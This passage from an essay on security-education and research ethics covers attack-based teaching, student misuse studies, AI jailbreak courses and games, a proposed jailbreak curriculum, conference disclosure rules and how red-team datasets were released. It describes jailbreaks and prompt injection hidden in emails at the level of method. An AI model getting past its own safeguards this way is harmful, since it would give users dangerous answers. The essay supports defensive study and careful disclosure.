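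Ford and Allen conceded that students probably learn more when the work excites them, and that virus writing excites them. They still judged that the trouble outweighed the benefit, though they saw no sign of immediate damage from Aycock's classes and called the public row "a storm in a teacup".

Both sides wanted students to work with attack techniques on a computer, but they disagreed about whether students had to create live malware. For viruses, Ford and Allen seem to have been right that this was usually unnecessary, because self-replication, the dangerous part, is also the easiest to leave out. Their method works less well for teaching students to get past a defence, since students can't practise that without a defence to beat.

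### What happened to the students

There is only weak evidence that students learn security better from attack classes than from defence classes. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) compared students taught through attacks with students taught through defence and found "a tendency" in favour of attacks, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019) recommends teaching attacks first but concludes that both approaches cover the same core concepts.

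*Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education* (Alashwali, 2014) reports a survey of 39 women at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia who had each helped carry out or present an attack as a class project. Of the 37 who answered the question, 29 thought the project had helped them understand security, but nobody tested whether it had.

Alashwali also asked students whether they might use their new skills on real systems in ways that caused damage or loss. Five of the 39 agreed, four were neutral and 30 disagreed. When she asked what would stop them, 35 of 38 named religion, 31 ethics, 22 the lack of any incentive, and only 18 fear of the law, although all of them had received a presentation on the country's cybercrime law and signed a form about it. The survey covered one class at one university, and agreeing with an anonymous survey question is very different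 from committing a crime, but five of 39 is still more than a lecturer would want.

In a 2013 case study that Alashwali summarises, Trabelsi and Ibrahim taught students denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops responding. About 85% of the students said they had tried the attack outside the isolated laboratory, and each semester the university's monitoring system detected considerably more such attacks after the class. *Ethical Hacking in Information Security Curricula*, which draws on logs and surveys, reports "potentially a high risk" of inappropriate and illegal behaviour but still recommends teaching attack and defence together.

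Both studies come from the same university in the United Arab Emirates, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The 85% figure also covers very different acts, since flooding a spare laptop at home counts as trying the attack outside the laboratory. The monitoring data is better evidence, because those attacks reached a network that other people were using. It suggests that many students experiment soon after a class, as Murray predicted, but it doesn't show whether they become criminals.

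For *When Good Ninjas Turn Bad*, Cook, Conti and Raymond (2012) interviewed security instructors about incidents in which students misused what they had learned. The interviews show that misuse happens and can damage a whole programme, but not how often it happens.

On the other side, teachers have offered their own assurances. Aycock told Gaudiano in 2006 that he knew of no student who had misused the material. But a clean record in a small class proves little. If none of sixteen students misuses a skill, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A lecturer would need about 100 students with no misuse to lower that limit to 3%, and would also have to be sure of hearing about any misuse.

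No study cited here follows graduates for several years or compares them with similar students who never took an attack class. The evidence is therefore stronger for taking precautions during the course, when student experiments seem to be common, than for any claim about what graduates do later.

### How hacking became an ordinary subject

Universities and companies kept adding hacking courses, and the precautions became routine, though no court or regulator settled the argument. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Ethical Hacking Lab* is typical. Over two weeks, students do ten supervised exercises in isolated virtual environments, under ethical and legal rules, and receive academic credit and a certificate from the network equipment maker Cisco.

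Contests helped too. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began organising a yearly security challenge in 2014, and the success of online competitions led one university to offer hacking sessions outside its formal classes in 2017, according to *ZenHackAdemy* (2019). Practice ranges, networks that exist only to be attacked, removed much of the risk of accidents. *Virtualization Based Ethical Educational Platform* presents one for denial-of-service attacks and reports that students completed more of the exercises on it than in a traditional physical laboratory.

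The antivirus company McAfee, whose representatives had vowed not to hire Aycock's students, itself advertised a session in which people could "create a Trojan horse" and take over a network of infected machines in a closed environment. *A “malware experience,” brought to you by McAfee?*, a post on a competitor's Sunbelt Blog, called the session unethical and compared it to a police station giving lessons in robbery.

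Breaking into practice systems became a normal part of a security education, as Aycock and Ledin had wanted, but writing new viruses did not, and Ledin was still complaining about that in 2011. The result was close to a compromise between the two sides, since students carry out real attacks against targets that nobody depends on.

### Courses on attacking AI

Teachers of AI red-teaming have mostly started from that compromise. The best-known public game is Gandalf, which the Swiss security company Lakera opened in 2023. Players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, and each level adds a defence, such as a filter that checks the reply for the password. HackAPrompt, a competition first held the same year, mostly asked entrants to make a model print a fixed, harmless phrase. In both games, people practise getting past a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous.

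University courses tend to teach jailbreaks as part of a broader subject. Harvard's graduate course on AI safety in autumn 2025, for instance, spent one weekly session on jailbreaks and related attacks. Commercial training teaches technique in more depth. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking ranges, built a course for AI red-teamers with Google that covers attacks on a model's prompts, its training data and the software around it. Microsoft has released the exercises from its own red-teaming class so that other teachers can run them. Learn Prompting, the company behind HackAPrompt, sells a professional certificate.

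These courses openly teach the classes of attack and why they work. The simpler games need no harmful answers, because a password or a fixed phrase is enough to prove success. Harmful answers are harder to avoid when the contest is about dangerous subjects. In 2025 HackAPrompt added a track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, which tests safeguards that matter far more than a password does. But the organisers of such a contest may end up holding the sort of answers that alarmed Petrie's chemist, so they need a plan for handling them.

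A certificate mainly shows employers that somebody can do the work. Like the British credentials for security researchers, it is not evidence of good character. The people most likely to misuse jailbreaks also don't need a certificate, if reports that armed groups train their own members are right.

### Ten weeks for thirty students

Petrie can copy a good deal from Calgary, but she has little use for padlocked computers or tape on the floor, because a jailbreak doesn't spread by itself as a virus can. A secure laboratory couldn't contain one anyway, since a jailbreak is usually short enough to memorise and works from any phone. Her main safeguard has to be the choice of which models students attack and what they ask for.

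The students would attack a small open-weight model on university machines with no internet connection, so a failed experiment wouldn't affect anyone else. Petrie would first train the model to refuse a harmless subject, such as soup. A student who got a correct recipe out of it would have beaten a real refusal without learning anything dangerous. Anyone can also check whether a recipe is right, an advantage that mathematics had for Nikolić and colleagues. But a refusal about soup may be easier to break than one about nerve agents, so the students' success rates won't apply to commercial products.

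She would teach from retired jailbreaks, meaning published ones that the main companies already block. Retired jailbreaks can work again, as DeepSeek's repeated flaw showed, so a safer test is whether a technique is already so widely published that teaching it to thirty more people makes no difference. Using public material also spares her most of Peter Junger's worry about admitting foreign students to his class. Her own jailbreak fails the test, so it should stay out of the course until the companies have dealt with it.

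| Weeks | What the students do | What they work on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Study the law, company terms and past disputes, then sign an agreement | No model yet |
| 3 | Learn how refusals and classifiers work by switching them on and off | The soup model |
| 4–5 | Reproduce old jailbreaks from several classes and explain why each works | The soup model, with a defence added each session |
| 6 | Measure refusals, the accuracy of answers and the effect of repeated tries | Their own results |
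| 7–8 | Build a classifier that stops other students' attacks | Attacks from the whole class, mixed with ordinary requests |
| 9 | Make an AI assistant leak a file, then prevent it | An invented company with dummy data |
| 10 | Write a private report to a developer and a public advisory | One attack from the course |

The first two weeks match the share of the course, a fifth, that Aycock and Barker spent on law and ethics. Weeks 7 and 8 borrow his best idea, making students defend against one another. Suppose fifteen pairs each write 20 attack prompts. Each pair could then train a classifier on half of the 280 prompts written by the others, and Petrie would test it on the other 140 and on 200 ordinary requests. A classifier that stops 133 attacks, or 95%, but also blocks 40 ordinary requests would infuriate its users. One that stops 119 and blocks four might deserve the higher mark, and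 students should have to argue about which they would rather run.

The agreement should forbid students to try their attacks on commercial services without the company's permission. Some probably will anyway, given how many of Trabelsi and Ibrahim's students tried their attack elsewhere. A permitted outlet would help, such as a public game or an open reporting programme whose rules they have read. If a student discovers something new, the agreement should require a report to Petrie and the affected developers, followed by a fixed waiting period. It shouldn't let the university silence the student permanently, which was the worst feature of the bounty contracts.

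The lecturer could put the syllabus, the defence exercises and the soup model online for anyone. She could share the scripts that generate attacks in bulk only with other lecturers who ask for them, because a stranger gains more from the scripts than from an explanation, and students need them only in the laboratory.

She could also collect the evidence that the Calgary dispute lacked. A year after the course, she could use an anonymous survey to ask her students, and students from an ordinary security course, whether they had attacked a system outside class, whose it was and whether they had permission. She would need about 140 students in each group, or roughly five classes of each kind, to have a good chance of telling a misuse rate of 15% from one of 5%.

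## Academic review and the release of red-team datasets

Petrie can choose and supervise the thirty students in her course, but anyone could download her dataset. Conference reviewers will see her paper before the public does, so they may have a say in whether she releases the 600 prompts and the models' answers. They apply both ethics rules, which discourage authors from releasing attack data, and open-science rules, which encourage it. It is unclear whether reviewers are the right people to judge.

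### How security research got its ethics rules

Universities have long had review boards that approve studies of people. Security research fits this system badly, because someone who infiltrates a network of hijacked computers can affect thousands of owners without treating any of them as a research subject. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a 2026 study of the four leading security conferences by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, traces the field's ethics rules to arguments around 2009 about such networks. They led to the 2012 Menlo Report, which adapted the principles of medical ethics to computing. It asks researchers to respect people's autonomy, weigh probable harm against probable benefit, treat people justly, and respect the law and the public interest.

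Conferences were slow to take up the Menlo Report. The USENIX Security conference put one sentence about ethics in its 2013 call for papers, but none of the four conferences mentioned the report in a call until 2022, by which time one of them had been badly embarrassed.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to show that an attacker could slip flaws into Linux, the free operating system, by sending its developers small repairs that each introduced a new bug. They sent such repairs from anonymous Gmail addresses without telling the developers it was an experiment. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) accepted their paper for 2021.

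IEEE S&P (2021) acknowledged what its reviewers had missed. Four reviewers had put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed up. When the authors posted their abstract on Twitter and people objected, the chairs sent them to their university's review board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The chairs kept the paper. The whole committee investigated only after another project by the same group caused a public dispute in April 2021. It found that the board had received too few details, that the authors had deceived the developers without debriefing them, and that they could have learned at least as much from an experiment on a simulated project.

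The committee also found that the experiment did not support the paper's main claims. Three of the five patches contained deliberate bugs, and the Linux developers had accepted none of the three. The authors withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the Linux Foundation's advisory board recommended internal review of patches before researchers send them.

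The Minnesota dispute was about how researchers ran an experiment, while the dispute over jailbreak data is mostly about what they release afterwards. But Petrie's university board could easily give her the same answer, that a chatbot is not a human subject, and this would not help her judge whether her dataset is dangerous.

IEEE S&P responded by creating an ethics committee for 2022, and any reviewer could refer a paper to it by ticking a box on the review form. USENIX Security set one up the same year. IEEE S&P announced that its committee could reject papers regardless of technical merit, but Hantke and colleagues found that in practice these committees question authors and give advice, while the conference chairs decide.

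### What security conferences require

In 2025 USENIX Security became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. It rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly for omitting it. A former conference chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", and some junior researchers admitted copying the text from other papers or having a language model write it. The best defence of the rule was that the papers with the worst problems tend to come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them.

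Under USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), the ethics section is "strongly encouraged" for 2027 but no longer mandatory. This is reasonable for routine work, but reviewers should be suspicious of a jailbreak paper without one.

The disclosure rules are firmer. For 2026, USENIX wrote that "we expect researchers to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they are discovered", meaning privately, to whoever can fix them. Authors who submit without having told anyone, and have no convincing reason, risk rejection. For 2027, IEEE S&P gives authors until the rebuttal deadline, when their answers to reviewers' questions are due. Petrie reported her jailbreak six weeks before submitting, so she meets both standards. USENIX also expects authors who broke a service's terms to have weighed the risks and concluded that doing so was appropriate, though they can omit the details.

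The same conferences want authors to release their artifacts, meaning the data, code and other material behind a paper. USENIX Security introduced this policy for 2025 in its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024). According to its *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who did not comply faced "immediate rejection", even after conditional acceptance. For 2026, authors had to supply artifacts with their submission or explain why they couldn't.

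One acceptable explanation for withholding code was the need to stop attack methods "from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". This wording fits a jailbreak on a hosted model, because the author can release the code once the company has a classifier. But no defence will ever be deployed on the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so an author could read the exception as lasting forever or as not applying at all.

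The 2027 call is better on this point. It lets authors withhold an artifact because of "adversarial risk", with no time limit, but asks them to give it to the reviewers in confidence if at all possible. This makes it harder for an author with weak results to avoid scrutiny by claiming the artifact is dangerous, but later researchers still can't repeat the experiment. ACM CCS, another of the four conferences, encourages "partial, synthetic, or redacted artifacts" when authors can't share everything.

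USENIX normally publishes papers from the first of its two yearly rounds some months before the conference, but authors can also ask it to wait until the opening day. For 2027, that could give the companies almost seven more months, since final versions are due on 14 January and the conference opens on 11 August.

### What machine-learning conferences require

Most jailbreak research goes to machine-learning conferences, where researchers are more used to publishing data than withholding it. Even so, the security conference IEEE S&P modelled its 2021 ethics reforms partly on the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which already had an ethics review process and a code of ethics. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has authors add a short statement on their work's broader impact.

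NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, has the most detailed rules. NeurIPS (2026) says that authors who expose a security flaw should "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This is a poor rule for jailbreaks because it lets the owner set the terms. The second company's procedure would stop Petrie from publishing at all, and the third company has no procedure for jailbreaks. Her situation is not unusual, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* suggests that AI vendors tend to address new kinds of flaw in their policies only after academics have published on them. USENIX's rule is more useful because it lets authors argue for a different timetable and suggests an outside coordinator when many organisations are affected.

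The conflict between openness and caution is sharpest in NeurIPS's track for evaluations and datasets, which welcomes red-teaming studies. Authors must make their data public by the time they submit the final version, or NeurIPS may remove the paper from the proceedings. NeurIPS allows gated access, where users must qualify before downloading the data, only as "an exceptional measure". Such access must serve the public good, be open to a large section of the public, be quick to obtain, and remain available for many years. NeurIPS's example is medical records that anyone can use after learning and accepting the rules.

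A short course can help protect medical records by making careless users more careful, but it would not keep attack data from people willing to take the course and lie about their intentions. Access rules strict enough to keep them out would probably fail the openness requirement.

NeurIPS lets authors keep part of a dataset private so that developers can't train on it, but the public part has to be the paper's main contribution.

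| Conference | Telling the maker | Data and code | Who judges the ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | On discovery, unless authors justify a delay | Required at submission, or an explanation | Ethics committee advises, chairs decide |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | By the rebuttal deadline | Strongly encouraged | Ethics committee advises, chairs decide |
| ACM CCS 2026 | As for USENIX Security | Required, or an explanation | Chairs of each subject track |
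| NeurIPS 2026, main track | By the owner's procedures | Enough information to reproduce the results | Ethics reviewers advise, programme committee decides |
| NeurIPS 2026, datasets track | By the owner's procedures | New datasets public by the final version, with rare exceptions | Ethics reviewers advise, programme committee decides |

One conference could therefore treat a dataset as a good reason for secrecy while another treats it as grounds for removal. One researcher told Hantke and colleagues that one of the four security conferences had rejected a paper on ethical grounds and another had accepted it.

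### Whether another jailbreak paper is worth publishing

Reviewers must also judge how much a paper would teach, since a trivial result hardly justifies a risk. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay presented at ICLR in 2025, Javier Rando argues that many jailbreak papers contribute very little. He compares them to the ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to beat one another's scores at image recognition. A typical paper slightly changes a known attack and reports that it succeeds 5% more often on models already known to be vulnerable.

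In the full essay, on the ICLR Blogposts site, Rando argues that the main conferences should accept a jailbreak paper only if it finds a new kind of weakness, preferably in a defence claimed to be robust, or explores a new kind of system. Another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request wouldn't qualify. He notes that researchers still test defences with the automated attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 rather than its slightly better successors. This is good evidence that the field hasn't needed most of those successors.

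Rando reports the objection that small projects bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but thinks those people could usually work on something more promising. Another objection is that models are getting more robust, but he replies that much of the improvement comes from extra components around closed systems, which outsiders find hard to study.

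A stronger reply is that a result can matter to the public even if it adds little to science. When FAR.AI found that an old jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek's new model, it showed that the company had not fixed a known problem, though it discovered nothing new about how language models fail. Somebody has to run such tests, and universities reward researchers for publishing. But researchers can publish these findings in a short report or a leaderboard, without a new attack or any prompts.

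Rando's test is therefore a good way to decide what belongs at a major conference, but it is a poor guide to what is safe to release. A minor variant of a role-play attack teaches researchers little and probably doesn't help attackers much either. A new kind of weakness in a well-defended model is much more useful to both.

### Requests, attack strings and answers

A red-team dataset can contain three kinds of text, and they carry different risks. Much of the disagreement about releasing these datasets comes from treating the three kinds as one.

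A harmful request is a plain question, such as how to make a certain poison, used to test whether a model refuses. Most of these requests are safe to publish because anyone who wants the poison can already think of the question. The exceptions are expert questions that mention an unusual ingredient or a difficult step, because a reader can learn from them what to look up.

An attack string is the text that gets a request past a model's safeguards. Researchers need it to reproduce a result or test a defence. It becomes less dangerous as companies block it, except on open-weight models.

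A model's harmful answers stay dangerous even after every company has blocked the attack that produced them, yet they are the part of a red-team dataset that researchers need least. Researchers mainly want to know whether an answer was correct and useful, and an expert can record that in a score.

The danger of an answer also depends on which model produced it. In 2022 Anthropic published transcripts of 38,961 red-team attacks, including its models' replies. Paid workers had tried to get the models to say something harmful (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The company judged that the benefit to other researchers outweighed the risk of someone using the transcripts to train a more harmful model. This was reasonable for models that could provide little an attacker couldn't find elsewhere. It would be a bad precedent for a 2026 model that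 can do expert work, and Anthropic now runs its bounty for biological jailbreaks far more secretively.

### What dataset makers opened and withheld

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023 with their attack code, has about 500 harmful requests and a similar number of short harmful phrases. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 requests. Some of them ask for copyrighted text, and for these the researchers released digital fingerprints instead of the text itself, so a tester can check whether a model has reproduced a song's lyrics without being given them. This method works only when there is one correct text to match, so it can't be used for a dangerous recipe, which can be worded in countless ways.

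JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) went furthest towards openness. It includes 100 harmful requests and a public archive of attack strings with the answers they produced. The team showed the material to leading AI companies before releasing it. WildJailbreak, which the Allen Institute for AI released the same year, has many more attack prompts. It pairs the harmful ones, about 83,000 in all, with refusals, so developers can train a model on them without anyone having to distribute harmful answers. Users have to accept the institute's terms before downloading it, which discourages careless use but wouldn't stop someone willing to lie.

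WMDP (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model has knowledge that would help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Its multiple-choice questions cover neighbouring topics, so a high score suggests dangerous knowledge without the questions containing it. The researchers removed questions that specialists thought too sensitive, checked the rest against export rules, and restricted access to some of the biology texts they had collected for removing such knowledge from models. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks, using simulated tools so that their actions have no real effects. Some of its tasks are private so that developers can't train on them.

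Some later datasets are public, while others are restricted or unpublished. LLMail-Inject (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is fully open and contains 208,095 attempts to trick a simulated email assistant with instructions hidden in a message. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 difficult laboratory questions, which its makers did not publish. MLCommons also restricted the prompts in its 2026 jailbreak benchmark.

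| Dataset | Requests | Attack strings | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attacks, 2022 | Open | Open | Open |
| AdvBench, 2023 | Open | Code to generate them is open | Short harmful phrases only |
| HarmBench, 2024 | Open | Code to generate them is open | Fingerprints of copyrighted text |
| JailbreakBench, 2024 | Open | Open | Open |
| WildJailbreak, 2024 | Open on accepting terms | Open on accepting terms | Refusals in place of harmful answers |
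| WMDP, 2024 | Open, after removals | None | Multiple choice |
| AgentHarm, 2024 | Partly open | None in the task list | None |
| LLMail-Inject, 2025 | Open, with a harmless goal | Open | None |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | Withheld | None | Withheld |
| MLCommons, 2026 | Restricted | Restricted | Not published |

Releases of the more dangerous datasets have mostly become more careful, though ten datasets are too few to establish a trend. AgentHarm withheld material to keep its test valid, while WMDP did so to keep weapons knowledge from spreading. The need to protect a test ends when the test is out of date, but the risk of spreading weapons knowledge may remain.

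The datasets from 2022 to 2024 are now poor tests of the leading models. These models refuse nearly all of AdvBench's plain requests, so the results no longer distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, and developers have had years to train on the list. JailbreakBench's early archive contains attack strings made for models such as Vicuna and Llama 2, which few people still use. GPT-4 already answered over 80% of WMDP's biology questions correctly in 2024. A year later, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the much harder virology test, while expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities.

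Older red-team datasets still have some uses. Researchers can test new attacks on the old requests, which saves writing new ones and makes results comparable. WMDP can show whether a developer has removed knowledge from an open-weight model. Old attacks can also still reveal that a developer has been careless. But a perfect score on AdvBench in 2026 shows very little about a model's safety.

### Who should judge a release

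Authors know the material best, but they want to publish it, and in the Minnesota case an author stayed enthusiastic despite several warnings. Reviewers are more independent, but few can tell whether a chemical answer is dangerous, and they see the work only after it is done. One conference service that offered advice at an earlier stage closed because hardly anyone used it, according to a senior researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues.

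Reviewers also can't stop a release. Both USENIX and IEEE S&P let authors post a preprint, an early public version of the paper, during review. If a conference rejects a paper because its prompts are too dangerous, the authors can still post the prompts the same day. Two of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed weren't worried about rejected papers appearing elsewhere, and one said such papers have "basically no impact". This may be true of an author's career, but a working jailbreak is just as useful to an attacker wherever it is published.

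USENIX's list of conflicts of interest covers people who have worked with the authors or whose employers fund them, but it doesn't mention people who work for a company whose product the paper attacks. Such a person may be the best judge of whether a fix works, but also has a reason to want the attack kept secret. Chairs could ask for that person's technical opinion and leave the decision on release to others.

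No single group is well placed to judge the whole dataset, but different people can review each of the three kinds of text. Authors and ordinary reviewers can decide about plain requests, with a specialist checking the expert ones. For attack strings, the developers' evidence about fixes should count heavily, but an ethics committee without a stake in the product should decide whether a delay is still justified. A subject expert should review harmful answers about weapons and could veto their release. A conference can't stop a determined author from releasing them anyway, but it can make acceptance depend on respecting the veto, and most academics care about acceptance.

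Restricted release still requires someone to judge who should get a copy, and copies can leak. If 50 research groups have the attack strings and each has a 1% chance of losing control of them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%. With five groups it is about 5%. For many purposes, it is safer to keep the strings in one place and let other researchers send in their defences for testing, as long as somebody pays to run the service.

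### Petrie's 600 prompts

Each of Petrie's prompts wraps a plain request in her jailbreak. If she ran each prompt once on all four models, her dataset contains 600 requests, 600 attack strings and 2,400 answers.

A researcher with 600 red-team requests can publish most of them with her paper. A chemist and a security specialist should read them first, and might remove twenty that mention something an amateur wouldn't know to ask about. The other 580 would be safe to release but not very valuable, because HarmBench and similar lists already include hundreds of such requests.

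The attack strings are the valuable part of a red-team dataset. The developers already have them, and reviewers should get them in confidence, as the 2027 USENIX rules allow. The researcher shouldn't print even one as an illustration, because anybody who compared the wrapped prompt with the plain request could see what she had added and wrap any other request the same way. For the same reason, replacing the harmful request with a harmless one about soup wouldn't make the string safe to publish.

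She should replace the answers with a table of scores showing, for each prompt and model, whether the model refused, whether the answer was correct, and how much it would have helped someone. A second specialist could mark a random sample of 100 on Petrie's own computer, so readers don't have to trust one chemist. Once the specialists agree on the scores, she has little reason to keep the dangerous answers, and the reviewers never need to see them.

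This plan rules out the NeurIPS datasets track, where the public part of a dataset has to be the main contribution, so a security conference suits it better. Her ethics section should say when she told each company and what each did, explain why she broke the terms of her accounts, and name the condition for releasing the attack strings. For the hosted models, the condition could be that a fresh set of prompts, written with the same method, fails on all three. The third company could block the release indefinitely by doing nothing, so she should also name a date on which the ethics committee, or another independent reviewer if the committee has disbanded, will reconsider the decision.
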